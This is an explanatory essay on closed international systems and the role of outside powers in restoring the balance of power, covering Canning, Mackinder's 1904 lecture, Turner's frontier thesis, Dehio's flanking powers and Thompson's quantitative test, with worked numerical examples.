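# Closed world systems and the loss of outside powers that could restore balance

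## What an outside power is and what makes a system closed

In international relations, a closed system is a group of states with no outside power that could restore the balance when one member grows too strong. Modern Europe was not closed, and the states that tried to dominate it lost to coalitions that drew on strength from the continent's edges and from overseas. After 1945, the powers that had supplied this strength formed a single worldwide system, with no comparable power outside it. Scholars disagree about how much the lack of an outside power matters, and the same question arises for a future in which AI systems do most economic, administrative and military work.

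The best-known boast about using outside strength to restore a balance comes from George Canning, the British foreign secretary, who told the House of Commons in 1826, "I called the New World into existence, to redress the balance of the Old." He was speaking in a debate about military aid to Portugal, recorded in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary proceedings. Critics reproached him for having let a French army enter Spain in 1823 without going to war. Canning replied that the balance of power changed over time. A century and a half earlier, it had been between France, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and England. Russia and later Prussia had since risen, and each could add its strength to either side. Canning had resolved that if France was to have Spain, it should not have Spain "with the Indies", meaning with its American empire.

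Canning had done less than his phrase suggested. King's Collections' *George Canning* explains that he recognised the independence of Spain's colonies to protect British trade with Latin America and to keep France from annexing the Spanish empire. Campbell and Burns's *Balance of Power* judges that in practice the policy only denied France those colonies, and History Today's *Canning and the Pittite Tradition* remarks that later generations gave the phrase far more significance than the achievement warranted. No army from the new republics came to Europe. Canning had kept the stronger side from gaining more power, which is easier than what the outside powers of the twentieth century did when they added power to the weaker side.

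### Balance, hegemony and the ways of resisting

A *system of states* is a group of states that must each take account of what the others do. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) takes this test from the scholars Hedley Bull and Adam Watson. By this test, even a strong state can be outside a system. The Aztecs, for example, were outside the European system in 1450 because no European ruler had to consider them.

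The *balance of power* is a distribution of power within a system such that no single state can dominate the rest. It does not require equality. The phrase is used both to describe a condition toward which international life supposedly tends and to advise statesmen to defend that condition. Campbell and Burns blame much of the phrase's obscurity on this mixture. The definition here is only descriptive.

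*Hegemony* is effective control by one state over the foreign policy of others. It is a matter of degree, since a state may control two neighbours and leave ten alone. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical once a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily. The word "most" is necessary because even Rome, the usual example of an empire that took over its whole system, had Parthia and the larger German tribes on its borders. *Universal empire* is the extreme case, in which one state rules all or nearly all of a system.

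States that fear a hegemon can resist in two ways. *Internal balancing* means building up one's own strength, often by copying the leading state's army, technology or tax office. *External balancing* means forming alliances. The opposite of both is *bandwagoning*, or joining the stronger side. Kaufman and colleagues count a state as bandwagoning if it allies with the would-be hegemon to beat a local rival, however much the rival frightens it, because the alliance does nothing to check the strongest power. Very weak and exposed states bandwagon to survive, and others do it for a share of the spoils. A tempting middle course is *buck-passing*, which means staying out and leaving the states nearest the danger to stop it.

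An *outside power* is a state that lies at or beyond the edge of a system and whose main resources a would-be hegemon inside the system cannot reach. The standard example is the United States in the nineteenth century. Abraham Lincoln said in 1838 that all the armies of Europe, Asia and Africa together, with a Bonaparte in command, could not take a drink from the Ohio by force. Campbell and Burns, who quote the speech, treat distance as friction in the balance of power. It protected the Americans but also made it slow and expensive for them to intervene in Europe. An outsider able to help may also not want to. During the Napoleonic Wars, when many in Britain feared that one man might dominate the world, Americans cared mostly about neutral rights and freedom to act in their own hemisphere.

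An *outside reserve* is any strength not yet committed to a system that could be used against a would-be hegemon. An outside power is the largest kind of reserve. Colonies beyond a hegemon's reach can also serve as reserves, as can a group of armed exiles with a safe place to train.

### Four meanings of "closed"

Writers who call a system closed may mean any of four things, and they often slide from one to another.

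Writers sometimes call a system closed because no unclaimed land remains. The geographer Halford Mackinder (1904) chiefly meant this when he announced, in *The Geographical Pivot of History*, that the world was becoming one closed political system. "Unclaimed" here means unclaimed by any state in the system, since people were living on nearly all of this land. Such land affects the balance because a state that can expand outward has less reason to expand at its neighbours' expense, and the neighbours can match its gains in the same way. But a state can claim land long before settlers take it up. The American historian Frederick Jackson Turner warned that his country's free land was gone, and settlement had reached the west coast by 1890. Yet Kearns (1984), in *Closed space and political practice*, points out that settlers took up more land under the Homestead Act of 1862 after 1890 than before.

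A second meaning of "closed" is that no uncommitted power remains, meaning that no strong state outside the system could still choose a side. This has little to do with how much territory is unclaimed. By 1904 the great powers had divided up almost all the land on earth, yet the United States still took no regular part in Europe's balance. Today no state owns the high seas or the Moon, but there is no power there that could join a coalition.

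"Closed" can also mean that no new entrants will come. When Canning listed rising nations, he assumed that newcomers would keep appearing. Kaufman and colleagues describe how conquest can itself produce them. An empire that annexes the states on its border meets peoples who had lived outside the system. These peoples have reason to organise themselves as states under pressure from their new neighbour, and the empire then faces new opponents. The process needs a supply of peoples beyond the border, so it stops when the frontier reaches the sea or another empire. After that, a power can still rise from inside the system, as Prussia did.

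The last meaning, which concerns people more than states, is that there is nowhere to flee. Rulers are somewhat limited in what they can demand of subjects who can leave, and exiles can also use a refuge as a base. This use of refuge was the central issue in the debate of 1826. Spain had armed Portuguese exiles and sent them back across the border, while Britain sheltered Spanish refugees on condition that they mounted no expeditions against Spain, and more than once stepped in to stop them. This sort of flight requires only two states on bad terms, so a system with no outsiders can still offer refuge as long as it stays divided, but a universal empire with nothing beyond it cannot.

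A system can therefore be closed in one sense and open in another. Medieval Christendom, which Mackinder considered an earlier closed system, had little room to expand, yet newcomers kept breaking in from the steppe and the sea. After 1900 there was hardly any land left to claim, but Kearns notes that emigration from Europe continued. A fully closed system has no outside power, no unclaimed space and no likely new entrant. Of these three conditions, the lack of an outside power matters most for the balance.

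### An example with numbers

Suppose a system has four states. A has 40 units of power, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 15. Suppose also that the side with the larger total wins, which is a simplification of real wars. E is outside the system and has 50 units that A cannot reach.

| Line-up | A's side | Against A |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D all oppose A | 40 | 60 |
| D stays neutral | 40 | 45 |
| C stays neutral | 40 | 40 |
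| D joins A, C stays with B | 55 | 45 |
| D joins A, C stays neutral | 55 | 25 |
| The same, and E joins B | 55 | 75 |

Together, the three smaller states can hold A with a good margin, but the margin is less safe than it looks. They can still hold A if D becomes neutral, but not if D changes sides, because the coalition then loses D's 15 units and A gains them. If D joins A and C stays out of the war, B faces 55 units with 25, and C will probably be next.

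E's arrival reverses the result, 75 to 55. B needs a little more than 30 extra units to win, so E can lose almost two fifths of its strength to distance and delay and still tip the war. E may also have much of its effect without fighting. Before joining A, D has to consider whether A will win, which is doubtful while E is there. Without E, bandwagoning is safer, so losing an outside power can loosen a coalition well before any war.

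E has rescued B, C and D from A, a would-be hegemon with 40 units, but E has 50 and is now the strongest state in the system. Whether B, C and D are better off depends on what E wants and whether it withdraws. The German historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's outside powers saved the European balance and then replaced it. He called them *flanking powers* because they stood on Europe's western and eastern wings and drew on lands beyond it. Once E has joined the system, no state of its size is left outside to counter it.

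Now take E away altogether. Four things could still stop A.

One is coalition discipline. B, C and D have 60 units between them and win if they hold together, but each would like the others to bear the burden. A can exploit this by offering D a slice of B's territory or promising to leave C alone. Kaufman and colleagues add that the danger is seldom as plain as in a table: there may be more than one candidate for hegemony, and a state may reasonably fear a weaker neighbour more than a stronger power far away. Sixty units under three governments are also worth less than sixty under one, and nobody knows beforehand how much less. Kenneth Waltz (2000), an American theorist who thinks balances generally do form, concedes that the cohesion and strength of coalitions are hard to estimate.

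The others could also grow faster than A. Suppose D has joined A, and B and C have allied against them, 45 against 55. If B and C grow three per cent a year faster than A's side, they draw level in about seven years. B alone, starting from 25, would need about twenty-seven. Growth can therefore close a narrow gap fairly soon, but a wide gap takes so long that the others would need some other way to gain time. The quickest way to grow is to copy A's methods, and techniques do spread, but the reforms that make a state stronger also take something away from powerful people inside it, and Kaufman and colleagues expect those people to resist.

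Weapons that favour defence would help more quickly. A and D together have an advantage of 2.2 to one against B alone. If an attacker needs three to one, they would need 75 units to take B and 60 to take C, but they have only 55. A by itself could not even take D. Everyone is then safe without any alliance, and the coalition's lack of discipline hardly matters. If an attacker needs only two to one, A and D can take B. A moderate change in military technology can therefore decide the outcome without changing any state's total. These weapons also help whoever holds the ground, so if A did manage to take B, they would help A keep it.

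The balance also depends on how much strength a state gains or loses by holding what it conquers. Suppose A takes B, and D, alarmed, comes back to C's side. If A can put all of B's strength to its own use, it has 65 units against 35 and wins. If B's people rebel, so that the occupation yields nothing and ties down 10 of A's units, A has 30 free units against 35 and is worse placed than before it took B. Political scientists disagree about which case better describes modern economies. Kaufman and colleagues cite work on both sides and find that ancient empires also varied, with some much better than others at turning conquered land into further power. They expect a single state to overturn the balance more easily where conquests add up in this way.

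None of the four checks depends on an outside power, but each has a weakness that A can exploit: it can bribe an ally away, strike before the others catch up, find a way past the defence, or learn to govern what it takes. If E could still intervene, the smaller states could fail at several of these and still recover. Without E they have only the internal checks, and the views on closed systems differ on whether those are enough.

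## The claim of 1904 that the world had become one closed system

The idea that the world had become one closed system is older than the worry about a missing outside power. Its best-known statement is a lecture Halford Mackinder gave to the Royal Geographical Society in London on 25 January 1904. Mackinder, who taught geography at Oxford and directed the London School of Economics, divided European history into three ages. Europe was a closed system in the first age and an open one in the second, and in the third, which was just beginning, the whole world formed a closed system.

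### Three ages of Europe

Medieval Christendom had little room to expand, with the Sahara to the south, an unknown ocean to the west, and ice and forest to the north. For a thousand years, horse-riding peoples came from the east through the gap between the Urals and the Caspian Sea and rode as far as Hungary, while Vikings raided the coasts and rivers. Neither could overwhelm Europe, because the riders lost their advantage where the grass ended and the Vikings were strong only near water. Mackinder thought the pressure had even helped Europe. Danish and Norman conquerors had forced the small English kingdoms to unite, and fear of the Huns had put Franks, Goths and Romans on the same side at the battle of Châlons. The outsiders in this account are enemies who give their victims a reason to unite, and nobody looks to them for rescue.

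The second age, which Mackinder called the Columbian epoch, began when sailors reached America and rounded the Cape of Good Hope. Europeans could now sail to the far coasts of Asia and put pressure on the steppe peoples from behind. By his estimate, Europe gained access to more than thirty times as much sea and coastal land as before. He thought it met "almost negligible resistances" from the people who already lived there.

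That age ended soon after 1900. Missionaries, soldiers, farmers, miners and engineers had followed the explorers so closely that states claimed each new region almost as soon as it appeared on the map. A state that wanted more land would now have to fight another state for it. Mackinder concluded that an upheaval, which could once dissipate in the open country around the system, would now be "sharply re-echoed from the far side of the globe" and would shatter whatever was weak in the political and economic order. He likened the difference to that between a shell landing in an earthwork and one landing inside a building or a ship.

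The comparison confuses room to expand or leave with connections between distant places. A shock can only come back from the far side of the globe if something carries it. Steamships, telegraph cables and bank credit did so, and they would have done so even if half of Africa had remained unclaimed. Spencer Wilkinson, a writer on naval strategy who spoke after the lecture, made roughly this point. He said that the idea of a single world system was not altogether new, and he attributed the change to steam navigation. If he was right, shocks had begun to come back decades earlier, and this owed little to the last territorial claims.

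Mackinder's second conclusion was that states that could no longer gain by claiming empty land would have to compete by getting more out of what they already held. He believed that statesmen were already turning from territorial expansion to "the struggle for relative efficiency". This worried him for Britain, which he had earlier counted as one of five world states, alongside France, Germany, Russia and America. A very efficient island can still lose to a moderately efficient rival several times its size, and *Mackinder's World* (American Diplomacy, 2000) quotes his fear that Britain could not stay ahead of powers that drew on the resources of half a continent.

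### Railways and the Eurasian interior

Mackinder looked to transport to work out which state would dominate, because closure alone did not determine this. The centre and north of Eurasia contain some nine million square miles with no usable waterway to the ocean. Horsemen had once ruled this region, and navies could not reach it. Steamships and the Suez Canal had recently favoured sea power, while the first railways mostly served the ports. He argued that transcontinental railways would now favour land power, above all on the steppe, where timber and stone for roads were scarce and trains could replace horses directly.

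He backed this with a calculation about freight. Goods that go by sea need handling four times: at the factory, at the export wharf, at the import wharf and at the inland warehouse. A railway truck that runs all the way needs only two handlings. Sea trade can therefore reach inland only to the line where

four handlings + sea freight + rail freight from the port = two handlings + rail freight for the whole journey.

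English coal shipped by sea and German coal sent by rail were said to cost about the same halfway across Lombardy. Deep inside Russia and Mongolia, the sea route would always cost more, so Mackinder expected a vast economy to develop there beyond the reach of ocean trade. Armies could also use the railways. Russia already had an army in Manchuria, at the end of a line some 6,000 miles long, and he thought this was as good a sign of land power as the British army in South Africa was of sea power.

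Mackinder called the interior of Eurasia the pivot area, and Russia, which held it, the pivot state. Around it lay an inner crescent of Germany, Austria, Turkey, India and China, and beyond that an outer crescent of Britain, South Africa, Australia, the United States, Canada and Japan. In 1904 Russia was still weaker than the states around it. If it spread over the edges of Eurasia, perhaps in alliance with Germany, it could spend the wealth of a continent on warships, and "the empire of the world would then be in sight". France would then have to join the overseas powers. Their navies would support armies in bridgeheads from France to Korea, and the pivot allies would have to pay for soldiers when they would rather pay for ships.

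This plan shows that Mackinder's closed world still had plenty of outside powers. He described the countries of the outer crescent as bases that Eurasian land power could not reach, and he took it for granted that they would help. He feared that the hegemon might one day build a fleet large enough to reach them. This fear is the closest the lecture comes to the later worry that no outside power would be left.

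The sharpest objection that night came from Leo Amery, later a Conservative minister. Airminded's *It's That Man Again* reprints part of his reply, in which he said that air travel would in time supplement ships and railways. The winners would then be the peoples with the greatest industrial base and the most science and invention, whether they lived on an island or in the middle of a continent. The Wright brothers had made their first powered flight weeks before. Mackinder had partly anticipated this objection, since he credited the Columbian sailors with the widest possible mobility "short of a winged mobility".

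Amery's objection considerably weakens Mackinder's claim about the pivot but barely affects his claim that the world had become a closed system. If industry and invention decide which powers succeed, relative efficiency matters even more than Mackinder thought. Aircraft would also shrink the distance that kept the outer crescent safe, so if Amery was right, fewer places would be beyond the reach of other powers than on Mackinder's map.

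The Russo-Japanese War soon gave Mackinder's argument a rough test. Within a fortnight of the lecture, the Japanese navy attacked the Russians at Port Arthur, as Butlin recounts in a study of the lecture's place in imperial defence policy. By 1905 Russia had lost the war. Mackinder could answer that he had called the Trans-Siberian railway "a single and precarious line" and had never said that Russia was already the strongest. The war does not fit Amery's rule very well either, because Russia had more industry than Japan. Japan won with forces that were better organised and much nearer to the fighting.

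The French geographer Yves Lacoste also finds organisation missing from the theory. In *"The Geographical Pivot of History": A Critical Reading*, Lacoste (2012) calls the theory determinist and objects that a plain of that size cannot sensibly be a pivot. His better argument concerns the Mongols. They had the same grassland for centuries, but they built an empire only when one leader overcame the rivalries between tribes, and the empire declined when his successors revived them. They also ran a fast relay post and governed China through Chinese officials. If Lacoste is right, holding the interior gives a state an opportunity, but the state still needs institutions that can hold together over such distances. Mackinder acknowledged that the actual balance of power depended on the numbers, equipment and organisation of peoples as well as on geography, but he thought geography easier to measure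 and gave it nearly all his attention.

### The claim restated in 1919 and 1943

In *Democratic Ideals and Reality*, Mackinder (1919) used the First World War as new evidence for his 1904 claim. He wrote that explorers had now reached both poles and that there was "no longer elasticity of political expansion". This time he compared human actions to the air waves from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which spread around the globe, converged on the opposite side and travelled back to where they had started. Human actions would now spread and return in the same way, he argued, so a long war was bound to draw in every considerable state.

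On the second page of the same book, Mackinder observes that there had been a world war about every hundred years for the last four centuries. This is awkward for his argument, because nearly all of those wars fell in the Columbian epoch, when there was supposedly open space to absorb the shock. In the Seven Years' War, for instance, Britain and France fought in North America and India as well as in Europe. Land overseas gave them more to fight over instead of easing their rivalry.

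The book also explains how closure can end a contest for good. Mackinder calls a sea "closed" when one land power holds all its shores. After the battle of Actium, Rome held the whole Mediterranean coast and needed only a few police vessels to keep command of the water, since no enemy had a harbour from which to launch a fleet. The Macedonians had earlier done the same to the Greeks and Phoenicians in the eastern Mediterranean. Rome's sea stayed closed for centuries, until the empire weakened and Norsemen and Saracens sailed in from outside. If one power held all the shores of the ocean, there would be no outsiders left to reopen it.

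Mackinder now believed that the layout of land and sea favoured the growth of empires and, in the end, of a single world empire, though he did not think this was inevitable. He wanted a League of Nations with enough force to uphold the law between great and small states. He admitted that one nation might conquer all the others, or that the international power set up to restrain it might itself become a tyranny.

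Mackinder repeated the claim of closure for the rest of his career. In 1934 he wrote that men had "suddenly realised" that the world was "a closed and locked system", in a passage that Kearns quotes. His last important statement was "The Round World and the Winning of the Peace", a 1943 article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. In it he still described the Eurasian interior as the greatest natural fortress on earth, but he set against it an alliance across the North Atlantic, with a bridgehead in France, an island airfield in Britain, and a reserve of trained people, farms and factories in the eastern United States and Canada. This was in effect an outside reserve, although the United States was about to become a permanent member of the system it was rescuing.

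### Turner's safety valve

Mackinder had an American predecessor in Turner, who read *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* to historians in Chicago in July 1893. The paper began with a notice from the 1890 census. Census takers had drawn the frontier where settlement thinned to fewer than two people per square mile, but they had stopped because scattered settlements had broken up the empty area so much that no line remained. Turner held that free land, and the steady movement of settlers into it, explained American development. The land was free only to the settlers, who, as he noted, had won each successive frontier in a series of Indian wars.

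Turner argued that free land supports democracy because it lets an ordinary man make an independent living, which gives him economic power and, in turn, political power. New western states let more men vote, and eastern states that were losing people to them had to do the same. But Turner also blamed frontier individualism for corrupt appointments, loose business morals and reckless paper money.

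Turner's *Contributions of the West to American Democracy* (1903) describes the frontier's effect on those who stayed behind. Whenever capital pressed on labour in the East, or political restraints grew tighter, the frontier offered a "gate of escape". Men would not accept low wages and a permanently inferior place when they could go west and have a farm. On this account, most workers did not need to leave, because employers knew that they could. An outside power can protect a weak state in the same way, without sending soldiers.

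Fewer people could probably leave for the frontier than Turner suggested, and the frontier did most for those who already had something to sell. The 1837 settlers' guide he quotes describes its poorest pioneer as setting out with a horse, a cow and some pigs, and with a family to feed until the first harvest. A labourer without savings had none of these animals.

Turner expected American energy to go on demanding "a wider field for its exercise" after the frontier closed, and he looked for substitutes for the frontier. According to Kearns, he grouped its closing with three other changes: a few owners controlled the basic industries, the country was acquiring imperial interests, and socialism was becoming an issue that divided the parties. Turner thought laws and ideals would have to do for democracy what land had done.

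Turner and Mackinder both feared the loss of spare room, which Turner thought had relieved pressure between classes inside one country and Mackinder thought had relieved pressure between states. Both thought that the system would become more rigid without it, and that people would have to settle quarrels they could once walk away from. Turner also thought that danger from the Indians had led the colonies to act together, much as Mackinder thought the steppe riders had led Europe to do. Neither was mainly asking who would come to help if one state overpowered the rest, a question that became urgent only after two world wars, when Ludwig Dehio asked it about Europe.

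### Whether they were early or wrong

The historian James Malin grouped the two men in 1944 as examples of "closed-space" thinking, and attributed the resemblance to ideas that were common at the time. Kearns found this explanation inadequate. In his account, anyone who wanted to be taken seriously in public debate around 1900 had to use evolutionary language, and a geographer or historian could do so by treating societies as organisms that compete for space. Such competition is fierce only if the space is full, so both men had a motive, unrelated to land records, to declare it full.

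Turner and Mackinder also each had a political programme. Turner's history supported the Progressives, an alliance of better-off farmers and urban professionals who wanted the state to restrain big business without adopting socialism. Mackinder's politics were changing as he worked out the lecture. He had argued for free trade in 1899, but Blouet traces how he soon came to favour tariffs that would bind Britain and its dominions into one trading bloc with one fleet and one foreign policy. Amery, who disagreed with him in 1904, was his ally in this campaign and wanted much the same thing for the empire.

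The motive behind the claim does not make it false. But Kearns's evidence shows that the claim by itself determines very little about politics, because other writers started from it and reached different conclusions. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner used closed-space ideas to argue for economic expansion without political empire. James Bryce, a British Liberal, used them to argue for national self-determination. The anarchist Peter Kropotkin, whom Kearns (2004) compares with Mackinder, also wanted a geography suited to a time when exploration was over, though his politics were very different from Mackinder's. By 1931 the idea had reached literature, when the French poet Paul Valéry wrote that the time of the finite world was beginning.

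The homestead figures show that American land did not run out in 1890, and government irrigation later opened more. European business in the colonies had by no means reached its full extent by 1900. Kearns grants that both men could reply that their claims would eventually be proved right.

The reply that the two men were only early works much better for Mackinder than for Turner. Mackinder's claim was about ownership, and he was barely early, since by 1904 a state could annex almost nothing except at another state's expense. Turner's argument depended on land that a family could settle, and there the date matters. A safety valve that was still open after 1890 cannot have caused the troubles of the 1890s by closing. Any finite stock of land will run out some day, so saying that this one would does not explain the decade in which Turner was writing.

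Mackinder was right that the world's land had been claimed, but he wrongly expected statesmen to respond by giving up expansion for efficiency. Japan, Italy and Germany concluded instead that they would have to take land from others, as they did in Manchuria, Ethiopia and eastern Europe. They treated efficiency at home as a means to conquest. The strength of countries that Mackinder had placed in the outer crescent or at the pivot stopped Germany and Japan.

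## Dehio's argument that outside powers saved Europe's balance and then replaced it

Ludwig Dehio worked in the Prussian state archives in Berlin between the world wars and turned to the history of the great powers only after 1945, to explain Germany's defeat. He thought that Germany had taken on a role that Spain and France had played before it, and had lost for much the same reason. Most other writers at the time looked for causes inside Germany, in its national character or its leaders' blunders. Dehio set out his argument in *Gleichgewicht oder Hegemonie* ("balance or hegemony", 1948), published in English in 1962 as *The Precarious Balance*, and in essays from the 1950s.

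### New weights on the scales

Dehio held that the only thing the states of Europe had ever agreed on was that none of them should unite the continent, because the others would then lose their sovereignty. Whenever one state came close, the rest formed a grand coalition. Their common fear explains why the coalitions formed, but not why they won every time for four centuries. Luigi Majocchi (1988), in *Ludwig Dehio*, quotes the answer: the coalitions could always add "new weights, taken from the fringes of Europe and from the world beyond". Sea powers in the west brought in wealth from overseas, and land powers in the east brought in resources from the Eurasian interior.

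A sea power could do this only if it was also hard to invade. In Joshua Goldstein's summary of the book (*The War/Hegemony Debate 1*, 1988), Dehio took Venice as the prototype. When the great powers began to fight over Italy in 1494, Venice alone kept its freedom, because it was in effect an island. Portugal then took over Venice's business as the go-between for Europe and Asia, but it had a land border with Spain. In 1580 it lost its independence and its overseas possessions to Spain.

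In a 1951 lecture to a congress of German historians, which Majocchi reprints, Dehio also set out a theory of how would-be hegemons behave. A state that has beaten its neighbours on land comes up against an island power, and its experience of continental war no longer helps it. The challenger is new to the role and has inherited no experience from the last state that tried. The island power has fought such wars before, and its resources reach full strength only as the fighting goes on. The challenger improvises, raises the stakes and ends up gambling everything. Dehio called this the "daemonic" side of power, by which he meant a mixture of real strength and blindness about how to use it.

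### From Charles V to Hitler

Charles V inherited Spain, the Netherlands and the Habsburg lands in central Europe, and fought France through the middle of the sixteenth century. No western sea power was yet strong enough to decide the outcome. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, attribute his failure to a coalition between France and the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans were on the other side of the Habsburg lands from France, so Charles had to fight in two directions.

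His son Philip II took Portugal in 1580, which gave him two colonial empires. England and the rebellious Dutch, on Europe's western edge, joined the struggle against him. According to Dehio, the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588 began to drain Spain's resources and enrich its enemies, though Spain declined slowly.

England and the Netherlands mounted the first large naval blockade of the continent against Louis XIV, and they defeated the French fleet in 1692. This kept France from adding command of the sea to its great strength on land. When Louis later claimed the Spanish inheritance for his grandson, another coalition led by England beat him in a war that lasted until 1713.

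Napoleon faced Britain at sea and Russia on land. British victories at Aboukir in 1798 and Trafalgar in 1805 put Britain out of his reach. Dehio thought that without those defeats, Napoleon would never have had to march on Moscow, where he ruined his army.

Germany's wars drew in the largest outside powers of all. In the First World War, Britain's coalition needed the United States. In the Second, Britain and the United States managed to keep the Soviet Union in the war, and Germany had to fight the powers on both its flanks at once.

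Dehio was imprecise about which powers counted as outside Europe. He wrote that in 1917 Europe had for the first time failed to defeat a bid for hegemony by its own efforts, which makes sense only if Britain and Russia belonged to Europe. But they were also his main examples of powers that drew their strength from beyond it. Both were members of the European system that had most of their room to grow outside it, in territory a would-be hegemon could not conquer first.

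### The price of each rescue

While the continental states fought one another within much the same frontiers, the flanking powers expanded overseas and across Eurasia. They opposed every would-be hegemon partly so that they could keep expanding. For the first two centuries they seemed to be only guarantors of the European system. In Dehio's account, as Russia grew from the early eighteenth century, the flanking powers began to compete with each other in the intervals between the great wars, inside and outside Europe. Russia also expanded into Europe, taking territory piece by piece from its eastern edge.

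The settlement after Louis XIV restored the balance on the continent, where several powers of similar strength remained, but upset it at sea, where Britain soon had no equal. Continental efforts to weaken Britain could also strengthen the western wing in the long run. Dehio believed that the American Revolution would have failed without French help, so by striking at Britain, France helped create a much bigger island power.

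An example with invented figures shows why this could not go on forever. Suppose the continental states have 100 units of power between them, of which the strongest has 40. The powers on the edge start with 20 and grow by half with each rescue, while the continent's power stays the same. They have 30 units after one rescue, 45 after two, about 68 after three and about 101 after four. They outweigh the strongest continental state after two rescues and the whole continent after four, by which point even a hegemon who had united Europe could not match them. Rasler and Thompson likewise write that Europe could not bring in outside resources an unlimited number of times.

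Dehio dated the end of the process to 1945. The prospect of a Europe united under Germany had threatened the Soviet Union and the English-speaking powers' own positions as world powers, so they set their quarrel aside until they had won. After the victory, the continent's old contest for hegemony was over, and their unrestrained rivalry determined what happened in Europe, which they divided between them. Only western Europe escaped dictatorship. Dehio added that the war had hastened the end of European rule over other continents.

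Europeans formed coalitions against Spain, France and Germany, but never one strong enough to stop the outside powers that had rescued them. Before 1914, several leading German historians expected such a coalition to form against Britain, which they saw as the hegemon of the world's oceans. They thought Germany's mission was to create a balance at sea like the one on land, and Otto Hintze hoped that other peoples under British supremacy would join in. Dehio thought this was a disastrous misreading, because Germany needed security on land to challenge Britain at sea, and it looked like another Napoleon as soon as it invaded Belgium and France.

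Later research suggests that Hintze's coalition was unlikely in any case. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that states often combined against the strongest land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval and commercial power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. They argue that this is because sea powers seek access to markets more than other great powers' territory. An outside power of this kind can therefore grow very large before anyone resists it. Their explanation fits Britain and the United States better than Russia, which did seek its neighbours' land.

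### Why the peace of 1919 did not last

Earlier wars for hegemony had ended in a long peace. In 1815 the victors were severe with France but left room for reconciliation, and other strong continental states could balance it. Dehio thought the peacemakers of 1919 lacked these conditions. War and revolution had pushed Russia out of the system, and America, which had decided the war, soon withdrew. No power left on the continent could balance Germany, which had kept far more of its strength than Spain or France had after their defeats.

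President Woodrow Wilson had offered a way out. As Dehio understood him, Wilson wanted to replace a world of sovereign states, each ready for war, with a peaceful union of nations under Anglo-American leadership, rather than repair the European balance or set up a worldwide one. European statesmen found this naive and patched up the old system instead. France had counted on a British and American guarantee, and when America withdrew, France tried to compensate by exploiting the treaty as harshly as it could. Dehio judged that neither severity nor kindness could have solved the German problem within this framework. He was also unsure that Churchill's proposal to keep Germany disarmed would have produced a healthy situation.

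Dehio traced the effects of America's withdrawals and returns through the next decade. Five years of disorder followed its departure. In the mid-1920s American loans arrived, and Germany and its western neighbours reached the Locarno agreements on their borders. America withdrew again during the world economic crisis, which Dehio called the signal for Germany's race for revenge.

These years are the closest Dehio's work comes to testing what happens when an outside power leaves. Order got worse when America left and better when it came back, as his theory predicts. But Dehio conceded that America may have returned more for economic than political reasons, and the slump that ended the lending also drove millions of Germans towards the political extremes. Hitler would have gained from their misery even if Washington had kept its promises to France. The withdrawal probably made it easier for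 Germany to act on its resentment, but we cannot tell from the sequence of events how much of that resentment it caused.

### What Dehio expected after 1945

Dehio was sure that the German bid was the last of its kind, because no state on the old continent could ever again be strong enough to make one. He was much more careful about what would follow. At the end of the 1948 book he wrote that "the tendency to unite the globe" would continue unless people everywhere, by a miracle, changed their way of thinking and gave up the struggle for power. He declined to predict how unification would come about, and he warned against using the results of past contests between hegemony and balance to predict the result of a future one.

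His theory gives a good reason for this caution. Europe's balance had survived because outside powers could join it, and once those powers made up the system themselves, past rescues were no guide to the next crisis. A federation or a settlement between the remaining powers would also unite the globe, so a tendency towards unity need not end in conquest. Dehio himself recommended political union for Europe, and he complained that European governments sheltered behind American power while pursuing their own small interests.

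Dehio did not keep entirely to his own rule. As early as 1948 he described the United States and the Soviet Union as the old pair of island and continent enlarged to the size of the world. In an epilogue of 1960, which Goldstein summarises, he feared that world politics had begun to favour continental powers, because rockets and aircraft could now reach an island that no enemy fleet could approach. He believed that Soviet technology served a drive for world domination. He wrote that the West had lost its trump cards, though by no means the game. Dehio now expected missiles to strengthen land power, as Mackinder had expected railways to do. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having dominated Eurasia.

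### Thompson's test

Dehio relied on narrative and offered no measurements. Thompson (1992), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, tested part of the argument with data on armies and navies from 1494 to 1945. Thompson, a political scientist at Indiana University, belongs to a school that sees world politics as a series of long cycles, each led by one sea power, first Portugal, then the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States. Dehio concentrated on the land powers that challenged these leaders, so Thompson thought the two approaches would explain more together.

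Thompson measured land power by the size of European armies, using some 150 sources after finding that an earlier collection had exaggerated some of the figures. He changed his measure of sea power as ships changed. Up to 1654 he counted armed, state-owned vessels that could cross an ocean. From 1655 he counted ships of the line, with a minimum number of guns that rose over time, and from 1860 first-class battleships. He also used naval spending to smooth the jumps in technology after 1816. Rasler and Thompson explain that their school counts a state as a global power if it has at least 10 per cent of the total, and calls a state with half or more the leader, or world power.

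Thompson found that peaks in the concentration of power alternate between land and sea. The leading continental state's share of power rises while the leading sea power's share falls, and naval strength becomes concentrated again afterwards, at least partly in response to the continental threat. The sea leader's decline tempts a land power to try for hegemony. The attempt drives the sea powers to rearm, and either a new leader emerges among them or the old one recovers its lead, as Britain did.

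An anonymous reviewer objected that this was a strange way for a balance to work, since one would expect resistance to be easiest when sea power and land power peaked together and could offset each other. Thompson replied that the pattern could be called "synchronized alternation", because the decline of one kind of power sets off the rise of the other. In this pattern, the western flank was often weak when a challenger rose, and it won because it had time to grow stronger in a place the challenger could not reach. This differs from the usual picture of an outside power as a reserve that stands ready. Dehio similarly remarked that the island power reaches its full strength only during the war.

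The alternation does not prove that the outside powers decided these wars. Part of it may be arithmetic, since a leader with 50 of the world's 100 warships that sinks 20 of its rivals' ships raises its share to 62.5 per cent without building anything. Winning at sea therefore produces some of the concentration that is supposed to explain the win. We can also learn little from the naval figures about the eastern flank, where the Ottomans and the Russians mattered mainly for their armies.

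Dehio thought Portugal was too exposed to Spain ever to be very independent of it. Thompson disagreed, arguing that if this were so, Spain should have had an easier time breaking into the Asian spice trade before 1580, and the two empires should not have stayed as distinct as they did, even during the sixty years when Spain ruled Portugal. Both agreed that Portugal never served as a western flanking power against a would-be hegemon. Thompson's point still weakens Dehio's rule that a sea power needs something like an island to matter, since Portugal led the world's long-distance trade for decades without one.

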